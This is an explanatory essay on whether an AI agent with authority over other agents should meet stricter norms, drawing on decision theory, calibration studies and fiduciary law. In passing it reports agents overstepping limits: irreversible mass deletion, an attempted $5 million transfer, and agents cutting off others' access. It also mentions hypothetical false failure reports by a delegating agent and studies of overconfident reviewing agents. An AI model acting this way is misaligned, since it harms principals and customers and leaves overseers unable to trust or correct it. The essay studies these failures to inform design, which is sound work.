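# Should an AI with authority over another agent hold itself to stricter norms?

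## What authority over another agent is, and what a stricter norm would be

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, using tools to search, run code, edit files and send messages. Developers often run several agents together and put one in charge of the others. That agent divides and assigns the work, judges the results and may be able to stop an agent that goes wrong. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a study of how models handle subordinates that refuse to comply, reports that agents already manage other agents at scale, with no human approving each step. The people who train these models face the question of whether an agent in this position should meet a higher standard of conduct than it meets elsewhere. That question has a long history in the law and ethics of human authority.

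Authority over an agent means the ability to assign its work, grant or remove its resources, access or permissions, judge its output, or end its run. Any one of these is enough. A manager agent is an AI with authority over one or more other agents; engineers often call it an orchestrator. A subordinate is an AI or human agent under a manager's authority. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for.

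### How one agent comes to direct others

In the simplest arrangement, a single agent creates the rest. OpenAI calls this first agent the root in the multi-agent feature of its API. Suppose a developer asks for three agents to review a proposed code change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. The root spawns three subagents, writes each one's first task and decides how much of its own conversation to pass down. The subagents work in parallel, each with a separate context (the text the model works from). The root waits for their reports, reconciles duplicate or conflicting findings and returns one review to the developer.

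The root can take six actions to control other agents: create a subagent, send it a message, give it a further task, wait for an update, interrupt its current turn, and list all the agents with their status. No more than three subagents run at once unless the developer changes the setting, but the interface sets no fixed limit on their total number or on the depth of the tree. Subagents can create their own subagents, so an agent in the middle of the tree is both a subordinate and a manager.

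This authority is fairly limited. The root does not choose which tools a subagent gets, because the developer's request fixes one model and one set of tools for the whole tree. An interrupted subagent keeps its context, so it can resume work. OpenAI also tells every agent, in a standing instruction, that all team members are equally intelligent and capable.

Hierarchy has a practical appeal. Anthropic reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with a defined input and output, but struggle when they work with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear ranking among them.

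### The powers a manager can hold

Other products and proposals give the manager more authority than OpenAI's root has. Six powers recur across them: assigning work, funding it, granting access, judging the result, sanctioning the subordinate and ending its run.

The common core of authority over another agent is the power to assign it work. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) models a manager that keeps a graph of tasks, adds, removes and splits them, and gives each to a worker. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes contracts that can hold payment in escrow until the delegating agent, or an authorised third party, approves the result. An agent that passes on work may also pass on some of its own permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising agents, sets out ways to limit such a grant to a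 subset of actions or resources, to stated conditions such as a region, or to a maximum length of the delegation chain.

Judging another agent's work can do that agent lasting harm. Under the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, each approval becomes a signed certificate in the worker's permanent record, which other agents consult before hiring. They also warn that a delegator could set valid tasks and then falsely report failures to drive a competitor out of the market. Formal sanctions are rarer. In the coercion experiments of *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent can file binding reports against another, and enough reports trigger a formal review of the second agent's role. The researchers call that level of authority unrealistic. Stopping a subordinate, by contrast, is routine. The main agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can stop a running subagent or close its thread, according to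 OpenAI's *Subagents* guide.

An agent's title is poor evidence of how much authority it has. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which one session of the company's coding tool is the "team lead". The lead creates and assigns tasks, though teammates may also pick up unclaimed ones. It can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate can refuse with an explanation. A teammate working in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval, but the software approves the plan immediately, without the lead reviewing it. Requests for permission to run a command appear in the lead's session, but the human user answers them. The lead therefore has less structural power than its title suggests. Conversely, an agent that can cut others off has authority over them even if nobody has told it so.

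The subordinate may be a person. Masters and colleagues include both human and AI workers in their model. *Human Tool* (2026) describes a framework in which the AI leads the work and calls on people much as it would call software, within explicit limits on what each person can do and has consented to. Ride-hailing and logistics companies have for years used simpler algorithms to assign jobs and set performance targets, and Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing literature linking such systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks.

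### The shared credential

A hypothetical case helps compare the rival standards. A firm runs a manager agent and four worker agents. Each worker serves a different customer, and all four use the same credential, a digital key that gives its holder access to the firm's systems. The manager notices an unusual pattern of requests and suspects that someone is misusing the credential. It can lock the credential at once, but doing so would stop all four workers and interrupt service to all four customers, at least three of whom may have nothing to do with the problem.

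The set-up is close to existing practice. In a second OpenAI product, which runs agents in longer sessions, subagents inherit the main agent's connections to outside tools and the credentials for them, and the agents also share files. A shared key makes the manager's position harder because the key alone does not identify which worker, if any, sent the suspicious requests, and because the manager cannot lock out one worker without locking out the rest.

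A worker with the same suspicion but no access to the lock could only report it. The manager has to decide whether to use the lock, and doing nothing is also a decision, since any misuse then continues.

### What "stricter" can mean

The simplest way to tighten a norm is to forbid more acts. A rule could bar the manager from locking any credential that a customer's service depends on, whatever it suspects. Such a rule is easy to state and check, but it fails badly when the credential really has been stolen.

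A norm can instead permit the act but require more evidence for it. Let *p* be the probability, given what the manager knows, that the misuse is real. The manager may lock only if *p* is at least some threshold *t*. A stricter norm sets *t* higher for a manager than for an agent without authority. The right *t* depends on how much harm a wrongful lock or a missed theft would do.

A stricter norm could also require more procedure, such as giving reasons to the workers, keeping a record of what the manager saw, or submitting the decision to review. Procedure can come before the act. *Overlaying Governance*, for example, includes a form of delegation that is valid only if several principals authorise it, such as any three out of five. Procedure can also come afterwards, so that the manager may lock the key on modest evidence but must then promptly explain the decision and have it reviewed. Someone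 can want managers to explain their lockouts without wanting fewer lockouts, so people debating "stricter norms" will misunderstand each other if one side means procedure and the other means evidence.

A permission system determines which powers a manager has, so an engineer can use it to remove the manager's power to lock keys. A norm governs how the manager uses the powers it keeps. Permissions and norms can partly substitute for each other, but someone must be able to lock a stolen key quickly, and whoever has that power will need a norm for using it.

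To call a norm stricter, one has to say which mistake it guards against and whom it protects. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that immediately invalidate active access tokens throughout the delegation chain if an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or a detector flags suspicious behaviour. This is strict as a security policy because very little evidence is enough to cut access, but for the same reason it is lax in protecting a worker or customer who depends on the token. Raising the threshold *t* reduces wrongful lockouts but lets more real thefts continue.

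### To whom the manager owes its duties

The manager owes its first duty to the principal, here the firm. The firm wants its systems safe and its customers served, and in this case it may not be able to have both. An agent can also answer to several principals at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's. An agent keeps its duty when it delegates work. Under the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, it remains accountable for the whole task and cannot shift the blame to the subcontractor.

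Whether the manager owes anything to the subordinate is more contested. A human worker has interests that the manager can damage. Whether an AI worker does is an open question, and *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* expressly takes no view on whether AI systems have morally relevant experiences. One can still defend accuracy and restraint towards AI subordinates, because a false report of failure against an AI worker misleads everyone who later relies on the record, and a needless lockout hurts the customer whom the worker was serving. On those grounds alone, the manager owes the duty to the people affected rather than to the AI worker.

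In the formal model in Masters and colleagues, the manager's reward, *R*<sub>M</sub>, follows the human stakeholder's preferences over such things as cost, speed and quality, with penalties for breaking hard or soft constraints. Each worker has its own reward function. Unless all agents share one reward, *R*<sub>M</sub> need not include a worker's interests, so a design can easily leave them out. If the manager is to owe the worker fair treatment for its own sake, a designer has to add that requirement, most naturally as a constraint.

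Third parties are everyone else the decision affects. In the example, they are the four customers and anyone whose data the key opens. Their interests can conflict, since a person whose records a thief is copying wants the lock now, while a customer in the middle of an urgent job wants the manager to be sure first. A norm of "protecting third parties" therefore doesn't settle whether the manager should lock immediately or wait to be sure.

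### The two positions

An asymmetric standard is a set of norms that requires more of an agent when it holds authority than when it does not. There are several reasons to adopt one. A manager's mistake passes to every agent below it. Subordinates are badly placed to catch it since, as Tomašev and colleagues observe, current models tend to carry out any request that does not trip a hard safety rule. Law and the professions attach special duties to discretionary power over others, and there is evidence that holding power changes how people behave. On this view, the manager in the example should, because of its role, need better evidence before it locks the key, or owe the workers reasons and a review, or both.

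A uniform standard applies the same norms to every position, but what they require depends on the facts, so a manager must still take care when the facts call for it. The *Model Spec* has a norm of this kind: the assistant should take extra care with tool calls whose effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. This norm depends on the effect of the act. A supporter of the uniform standard would also consider the number of people affected, the quality of the evidence and the chance that anyone will catch an error, and would then ask what being a manager adds. Making conduct depend on rank is also risky, because a model that learns to be careful when in charge may learn to be less careful when it is not.

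Defenders of a stricter norm reply that agents often misjudge the facts, and their own reliability most of all. A rule triggered by authority applies even when the agent fails to notice that the stakes are high. Some procedural duties also seem to depend little on the size of the harm. For example, people think a supervisor who removes an employee's access owes the employee a reason even when the loss is small.

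The two standards will often recommend the same thing in everyday cases. Managers tend to face larger stakes, so even a uniform standard will make them more careful on average, and a manager's caution alone doesn't show which standard it follows. The standards disagree when the facts are the same but the agents' positions differ. Suppose that one of the four workers is about to run a database update that would take the firm's service offline for the same four customers, and for the same length of time, as the lock would. If the worker and the manager have equal grounds for acting, the uniform standard requires the same evidence and the same warning from both. Under the asymmetric standard, the manager owes something more because it is using a power over other agents, while the worker's update affects them only as a side effect.

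That last distinction is less firm than it looks. If authority is the ability to remove another agent's resources, a worker that can take down the database arguably has some authority. A designer who wants an asymmetric standard would have to decide which abilities trigger it. Where every subagent inherits the same tools and credentials, many agents will have some of those abilities without having been told that they are in charge of anything.

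## How authority changes the cost of a mistake

How sure the manager must be before it locks the shared credential depends on what a correct lock gains and what a mistaken one costs. Let *B* be the gain from locking the key when the misuse is real, and *H* the harm from locking it when nothing is wrong; *p* is still the chance that the misuse is real. Suppose for now that leaving the key alone costs nothing. Locking then has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. This is positive, and the manager should act, when

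*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer worked out thresholds for this decision in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule in the equivalent form 1/(1 + *B*/*H*).

Set *B* at 1, and say that wrongly stopping one worker costs 3 because its customer loses service in the middle of a job. If each worker had its own key, a lock would stop one worker, *H* would be 3 and the threshold would be 3/4, or 0.75. The shared key stops all four workers, so *H* is 12 and the threshold rises to 12/13, or 0.92. The permitted chance of error keeps shrinking as more workers depend on the key:

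| Workers stopped | *H* | Threshold | Permitted chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 12 | 0.92 | 7.7% |
| 20 | 60 | 0.984 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.997 | 0.3% |

In these figures, *B* stays at 1 however many workers share the key. In practice, a key that opens more customers' records is worth more to a thief. If locking the four-worker key protects four times as much, *B* is 4 and the threshold falls back to 0.75. Authority over more agents therefore raises the threshold only if it increases *H* by a larger proportion than *B*.

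The manager can also check before it decides. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for doctors, with a range between them in which the doctor should order a test first. Suppose the manager can ask a person to examine the logs, at a cost *c*, and the answer settles the matter at once. Checking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *c*/*B*, and better than locking immediately when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*H*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the second formula for a model that must either act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a human. More authority widens the range in which the manager should check first. With *c* at 0.3, that range is 0.30 to 0.90 if one worker is at stake, and 0.30 to 0.975 if four are.

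### The case for a single rule

The formula does not include rank. A worker whose database update would cut off the same four customers also has an *H* of 12, so with the same *B* it needs the same *p* of 0.92. A supporter of the uniform standard concludes that one rule, given the actual harm of a mistake, already makes managers stricter wherever their mistakes do more damage. On this view, a separate norm for managers is redundant at best. If it raised the threshold to 0.97, a manager with *p* at 0.95 would refuse a lock with an average net benefit of 0.35.

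Capable models can follow such a rule when told how much worse one mistake is than another. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether patients described in written cases needed emergency care, and told them how many times worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral. GPT-5.4 stayed close to the stated ratio across most of the range, as did DeepSeek's models when they could reason first. Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the instruction called for. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted when run without reasoning.

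Training can close much of that gap. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model on worked examples of the cost calculation. The model then chose correctly in every test except one borderline case, even on a type of task they had left out of training.

In these experiments the researchers supplied the costs, whereas a manager usually has to work them out. When nobody stated the priorities in the triage study, the models' implied trade-offs varied widely. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) withheld one or both costs from half of their test decisions. When small models had to answer directly, they identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11 to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised that to at least 85%. The single rule works only if someone supplies the true costs or the model detects that they are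 missing.

### When the manager estimates its own odds

The main objection to the uniform standard is that the agent holding the power also estimates *p*, the chance that it is right. A manager might be 95% confident that the misuse is real but be right in only 85% of such cases. Its confidence passes the 0.92 threshold, so it locks the key and expects to gain 0.35. On average it loses 0.95, since 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 12 = −0.95. If the lock stopped only one worker, the same overconfident manager would still gain 0.40 on average. So overconfidence that does no damage in a small decision can do harm when the same model controls more.

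Many models are overconfident by more than ten percentage points. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review code changes written by other agents running on the same model, which is close to how a manager judges a subordinate's work. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the change was correct, reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the tasks were hard, so the size of the gap may differ for current models or easier tasks.

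Models are not always overconfident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared eight models' actual accuracy with the accuracy their decisions implied, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most conditions, so a blanket instruction to be more careful would probably make those two worse. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models on long tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averages over whole runs also missed overconfidence that appeared only late, when a manager may well be deciding whether to accept the work or stop the worker.

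A good estimate of *p* helps only if the model acts on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or skip hard questions, with one point for a right answer and a penalty for a wrong one. At a penalty of 100, the formula requires 99% confidence to answer, yet the models almost never skipped. Their scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence and decided for it whether to answer. Most of these models were smaller or older than those in the triage study that responded when told how bad a mistake would be, which may explain part of the difference.

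The appearance of evidence can also change what a model does without changing its stated belief. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 leading models questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether a share price would rise over the next ten trading days. The models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Their stated probabilities hardly moved. In a related test, a panel of invented figures had about the same effect as a real one. Four models never made a forecast, three made one regardless of the panel, and three accounted for most of the effect. A manager that watches its workers through a monitoring dashboard sees a similar display.

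DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent that overstates its accuracy by a fixed amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. A manager with a ten-point bias can correct for it by adding ten points to the confidence it requires. This raises the threshold for the one-worker lock to 0.85, which the manager can reach. The threshold for the four-worker lock rises to 1.02, which is above the maximum possible confidence of 1. A manager with this bias should therefore never lock the shared key on its own confidence alone. It also needs a person, another source of evidence or a fast way to reverse the decision.

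Someone who favours a uniform standard can accept all of this and treat the agent's overconfidence as another fact the rule should take into account. The worker with the database update may run on the same model and have the same bias. This reply is largely right, so overconfidence supports a safety margin for any high-stakes act, whoever performs it. Whether managers need a special margin then depends on who else reviews the decision. A worker's risky proposal often has to pass a manager first, while the manager's own lock may take effect without review. If a person approves every lock, that reason for treating the manager differently mostly disappears. Tying the margin to authority is also practical, because a designer can check the permission system to see which agents can lock a key, and doesn't have to rely on the model to notice that the stakes are high.

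### When authority calls for action

So far, leaving the key alone has cost nothing, which is unrealistic if someone is using it to copy customer records. Let *W* be the loss from leaving real misuse alone. Waiting now has an expected value of −*pW*, and locking is better when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B* + *W*)

If *W* is 12, the threshold for the shared key falls from 0.92 to 12/25, or 0.48. The manager should lock even if the misuse is slightly more likely to be imaginary than real. In Pauker and Kassirer's version, *B* is the whole difference between treating and not treating a sick patient, so it already includes *W*. Listing the two separately risks counting the same loss twice.

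A careful doctor can have a low threshold for giving one treatment and a high threshold for giving another. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the examples of malaria and chemotherapy. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy, because it is so toxic.

Authority often raises *W* as well as *H*. If a worker hesitates to report its suspicion, someone else can still stop the thief, but nobody will if the only manager able to lock the key does nothing. With *W* at 12, a manager that is right 85% of the time loses 0.95 on average by locking the key and 10.2 by leaving it alone. A rule that required 0.92 confidence would make this manager wait, adding more than nine units to its average loss. Pausing to check can also do harm. If a quarter of the damage happens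 while someone examines the logs, the confidence at which the manager should lock first and ask afterwards drops from 0.975 to 0.78.

The triage study includes a case of a system that did too little. In an earlier test, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recognised only about 48% of clear emergencies and sent about 10% of the other cases to hospital. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, was good at ranking patients by risk. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by about half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They could not test the original service, but the result suggests that much of its failure came from too high a threshold for referral.

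Moving the threshold for acting usually reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while telling real misuse from false alarms more accurately reduces both. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measures the threshold and the accuracy separately in 44 open models. The researchers changed how ready four of the models were to act without significantly changing how well they recognised when action would help. Training a manager to be more reluctant would therefore not, by itself, make it a better judge of the evidence.

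### Appeal, exit and permanent harm

The harm of a wrongful lock also depends on how long it lasts. If the 12 units build up evenly over twelve hours, and the workers can contest the lock and have a person reverse it within one hour, *H* falls to 1 and the original threshold drops from 0.92 to 0.5. A quick appeal therefore lets the manager act on weaker evidence. For reversible acts, a duty to explain and review may protect subordinates better than requiring strong evidence beforehand.

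Agents rarely have this protection. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that they have "no court to appeal to". In one of its experiments, agents had conflicting tasks, and some cut off the others' access. A worker that is locked out may also lose the channel it could have used to show that the manager was wrong. A freelancer can drop a client who keeps making false accusations, but a subagent stays in the run that its manager created, so the same manager can repeat its mistake with the same workers.

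An appeal only helps with reversible harm. If half the 12 units are permanent, because the lock interrupts jobs that cannot resume, a one-hour appeal still leaves *H* at 6.5 and the threshold at 0.87. For the same reason, deleting a worker's files would be worse than locking its key. Models do not reliably pause before permanent acts. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash carried out an irreversible mass deletion without asking for confirmation. In another test, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account held too little money. These are selected examples of failures, so they do not show how often models behave this way.

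A chain of command can make an error harder to contain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted the messages between agents across 29,000 runs. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53% of their tasks, because the correct information could arrive by another route. Hierarchical teams and those that passed work along a line completed only about 3%. The experiment tested faulty messages rather than a manager's faulty judgement, and a hierarchy with a second channel between workers might do much better. Still, a manager's mistaken instruction reaches its workers through the same single channel. The manager also usually writes the plan. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add that long-range planning has no known right answer to check a plan against, and that early errors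 compound at every later step.

### Many copies of one model

A firm can run thousands of managers on the same model, and they may all make the same mistake. In August 2026 Anthropic reported experiments in which agents acted surprisingly alike. In one, agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of the 30 chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code). In another, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

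The duplicate branch name did little harm, but the job requests overloaded a resource that all the agents needed. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. It still expects many agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

Shared errors increase the average harm only if simultaneous failures do more harm than separate ones. Suppose a hundred firms use the same manager model, each with a 1% chance per day of a wrongful lock. If the errors are independent, about one firm a day loses service. If the managers always err together, all the firms lose service at once about one day in a hundred, and none do on the other days. The average number of wrongful locks is the same, but simultaneous locks can do more harm, for example because a customer's backup supplier has also locked its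 key, or because support staff can restore only a few accounts an hour. A manager that considers only its own firm will leave that extra harm out of *H*, however carefully it applies the rule.

A copy of the manager also makes a poor second reviewer. Suppose the misuse is as likely as not before any review, and a manager that is right 85% of the time concludes that it is real. If a second reviewer, equally accurate and fully independent, agrees, *p* rises from 0.85 to 0.97, which is enough to lock the shared key. If the reviewer is a copy that makes exactly the same errors, *p* stays at 0.85.

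Real copies fall between these extremes, but close to the second. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents on one small model failed on the same two-choice questions. The correlation *ρ* between their errors was 0.70. *N* agents are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4, and forty to hardly more. Part of the cause was training models on examples of preferred answers, a common practice that raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced it from 0.60 to 0.44. Mixing two model families reduced it to 0.40, at which ten agents are still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters.

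Buying from another company may help less than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. That measure probably exaggerates the problem. It subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast, so two models that gave nearly the same noncommittal answer to every question would also score close to 1. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers choose. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models share errors, especially when the models are large or come from the same company. A manager that wants a second opinion on the shared key may therefore learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as a log of which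 machine sent the requests, than from asking another model about the same pattern.

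## Fiduciary duty: how the law binds discretionary power

The argument from the harm that errors cause assumes a manager that is trying to get the answer right, but someone who controls another person's affairs may instead run them for his own benefit. For three centuries English and American courts have met that danger by holding fiduciaries to a stricter standard than everyone else. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, company director, lawyer or guardian, who holds discretionary power over another's interests and must use it for the other's benefit. The person whom a fiduciary serves is called the beneficiary or, where the fiduciary acts as an agent, the principal.

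### When a relationship becomes fiduciary

Courts started from the trustee, who holds property for someone else, and extended the trustee's duties to relationships that looked similar. If a new relationship fits no accepted category, a court examines its facts. Justice Bertha Wilson of the Supreme Court of Canada offered a guide in *Frame v Smith* (1987), in a dissent that later judgments adopted. She described a relationship in which one person has some discretion or power and can use it, without anyone's agreement, to affect the other's legal or practical interests, and the other is peculiarly vulnerable to that use.

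Wilson's marks have not made court decisions predictable. In *A Theory of Fiduciary Liability*, the legal scholar Paul Miller (2011) discusses two later cases that divided the same court. In *Lac Minerals* (1989), a small mining company told a larger one about promising land while they discussed a joint venture, and the larger company bought the land for itself. Most of the judges found a breach of confidence but no fiduciary relationship. In *Hodgkinson v Simms* (1994), a tax adviser recommended property investments without revealing that the developers were paying him. The majority treated him as a fiduciary, while the dissenting judges thought he would be one only if the client relied on him totally.

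The manager in the shared-credential example has all of Wilson's marks in relation to its workers, at least if an AI worker has interests. It alone decides whether to lock the key, and the workers cannot stop it. But an employer has the same marks. It can cut an employee's hours or close the office, yet the law does not make it a fiduciary for its staff. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, uses the employer example to show that control over another's welfare is not enough. On his account, the relationship becomes fiduciary when the powerful party takes on the job of serving the other person's interests, explicitly or through its conduct, and that person has good reason to depend on it. An employer undertakes to pay wages, but not to run the business for the employee's sake.

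### Power that belongs to someone else

Miller would drop the list of marks and keep a single definition, on which a fiduciary has discretionary power over another's practical interests. Power could mean access, influence or authority, but for Miller only authority makes someone a fiduciary. An office cleaner has access to the papers on a director's desk, and a newspaper can influence the company's fortunes, but selling the company's buildings takes authority.

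One of his reasons is that the law treats fiduciary relationships as deliberate. Someone has to grant or accept authority on purpose, whereas people can gain access or influence through luck. Discretion also makes little sense without authority, because the terms of a grant of authority can leave more or less room for judgement, while a person either has access to something or does not. Authority also changes what a person may rightfully do. Cutting a stranger open is an assault, but a patient's consent entitles a surgeon to do it within the limits of the agreed operation.

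In *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* (2013), Miller argues that a fiduciary's power never becomes her own, because it derives from the legal capacity of the beneficiary, or of a benefactor such as a parent who leaves money in trust. On this view, the duty of loyalty protects the beneficiary's exclusive claim to that power. A trustee who profits personally from her position has therefore used something that belonged to the beneficiary, even if the beneficiary has lost nothing.

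Miller reports in *The Fiduciary Relationship* (2024) that leading scholars have called the relationship indefinable, and that others think it is no different from ordinary private relationships once properly defined. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel treat fiduciary duties as the contract terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. Republican theorists justify loyalty as a protection against domination, meaning subjection to someone else's arbitrary control (summarised in Oxford Law Blogs, 2017).

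Miller's idea of authority is narrower than authority over an agent, which includes any ability to cut off another agent's access, however it was acquired. For example, a worker agent that inherits the firm's credentials may be able to lock the other agents out, though nobody gave it that decision to make. A designer who followed Miller would apply the stricter standard only to powers that someone deliberately conferred. That would help settle which agents the standard covers when many have overlapping permissions. Accidental powers would need a different rule, and the simplest is that the agent should not use them.

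### Loyalty, care and ordinary good faith

A fiduciary's duty of care requires her to make decisions with competent and informed judgement. Lange includes in it a duty to find out, so a fiduciary who could have learned something relevant but did not is in breach even if her decision turns out to be right. A manager that locked the key without reading a log it could easily have opened would breach this duty even if it had caught a thief. But the duty of care allows for honest mistakes, and most people owe some version of it to anyone they might injure.

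The duty of loyalty is more distinctive, and requires fiduciaries to avoid positions in which their own interest, or a duty to someone else, conflicts with their duty to the beneficiary. They also may not keep an unauthorised profit from their position. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) explains how the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, applies this duty to agents. An agent may not take a material benefit from dealings on the principal's behalf, support the other side in a transaction, or compete with the principal. The agent also may not use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

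Ordinary good faith requires much less than fiduciary duty. A shopkeeper who knows that a customer could pay less next door may keep quiet, as long as he doesn't lie. A buying agent who knows the same thing must tell her client, and she may not take a secret commission from the shopkeeper, even if his price is fair. Lawyers also use "good faith" for a duty that fiduciaries owe, which Lange defines as using authority only for purposes that fit the relationship and the beneficiary's reasonable expectations. He adds a duty of candour, which requires a fiduciary to volunteer the facts that the beneficiary needs.

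Courts are much less strict about the quality of a fiduciary's decisions than about her loyalty. Oxford Law Blogs explains that judges must defer to a fiduciary's discretion where their own intervention is more likely to be arbitrary. A director who makes an honest and careful investment will usually escape liability even if it proves disastrous. But a trustee who invests for herself, using an opportunity that came to her as trustee, has to give up the gain, however good the investment was. Fiduciary law therefore supports strict rules about whose interests the manager may serve when it decides whether to lock the key, but it lends little support to raising the threshold for locking it from 0.92 to 0.97.

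### Two honest men who lost

The strict rule on profits goes back to *Keech v. Sandford*, a Chancery case of 1726. A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it himself. In CaseMine's text of the case, the Lord Chancellor does not accuse the trustee of fraud and admits that it may seem hard to make a trustee "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". He still ordered the trustee to assign the lease to the child and hand over the profits. If trustees could benefit from a landlord's refusal, he reasoned, few landlords would renew leases for beneficiaries. Nobody could easily tell a real refusal from one that the trustee had encouraged.

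Two centuries later, the New York Court of Appeals extended much the same strictness to business partners in *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928). Walter Salmon took a twenty-year lease on a Manhattan hotel in 1902, and Morton Meinhard put up half the money to rebuild and run it. They shared the profits, but Salmon alone managed the building. In January 1922, with less than four months left on the lease, the owner of the land offered Salmon a new one that also covered several neighbouring lots and could run for up to eighty years. Salmon signed it through his own company, and Meinhard heard about it only in February.

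Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a trustee must meet "something stricter than the morals of the market place". He accepted that Salmon had very likely acted in good faith and that Meinhard might never have won the lease in open competition, but he treated neither point as a defence. Salmon had to share the new lease equally with Meinhard, except that he kept one extra share in the company to preserve his control.

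*Meinhard* is especially useful to supporters of an asymmetric standard because Cardozo put the heavier duty on Salmon expressly as the manager. Both men owed each other loyalty, but the landlord's offer came only to Salmon, and Meinhard could not compete for a lease he didn't know was on offer. But the court assumed that Salmon could have kept a lease on a distant building, and it left open whether warning Meinhard and then outbidding him would have been enough. Three of the seven judges dissented. One of them, William Andrews, thought that the rigid rule belonged to trustees, executors and guardians, and that in other relationships a court should examine the facts to decide whether the person had dealt fairly.

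In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), the UK Supreme Court declined to soften the rule. Three people had pursued for themselves a business opportunity that their principal had appointed them to pursue. They made about $170 million, and the courts ordered them to hand it over, less 25% for their work, according to Blackstone Chambers (2025). The defendants wanted to keep whatever profit they would have earned without a breach. They argued that courts already allow that kind of argument in contract and tort, and that the strict rule was outdated and draconian, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The decision to keep the rule was unanimous, though three of the seven justices disagreed with the majority's reasoning, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for profits*. A fiduciary can still keep a profit if the principal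 has given fully informed consent.

### Should a conflicted fiduciary be allowed to explain?

American trust lawyers call their version of the flat ban the "no further inquiry" rule. If a trustee buys trust property for himself without permission, a beneficiary can cancel the sale without proving that the price was unfair, and the court will not hear evidence that it was generous.

John Langbein attacked this rule in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005). He would let a trustee defend a conflicted act by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. He argued that the flat ban blocks deals that would help beneficiaries. It made sense when courts were bad at finding facts and trustees could easily hide what they had done, but trustees must now keep and disclose records, and lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses. Langbein also thought the ban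 no longer described the law very well, because legislatures and courts had made so many exceptions, such as letting banks invest trust money in their own funds. Company law had already replaced a similar ban on self-dealing by directors with more flexible review.

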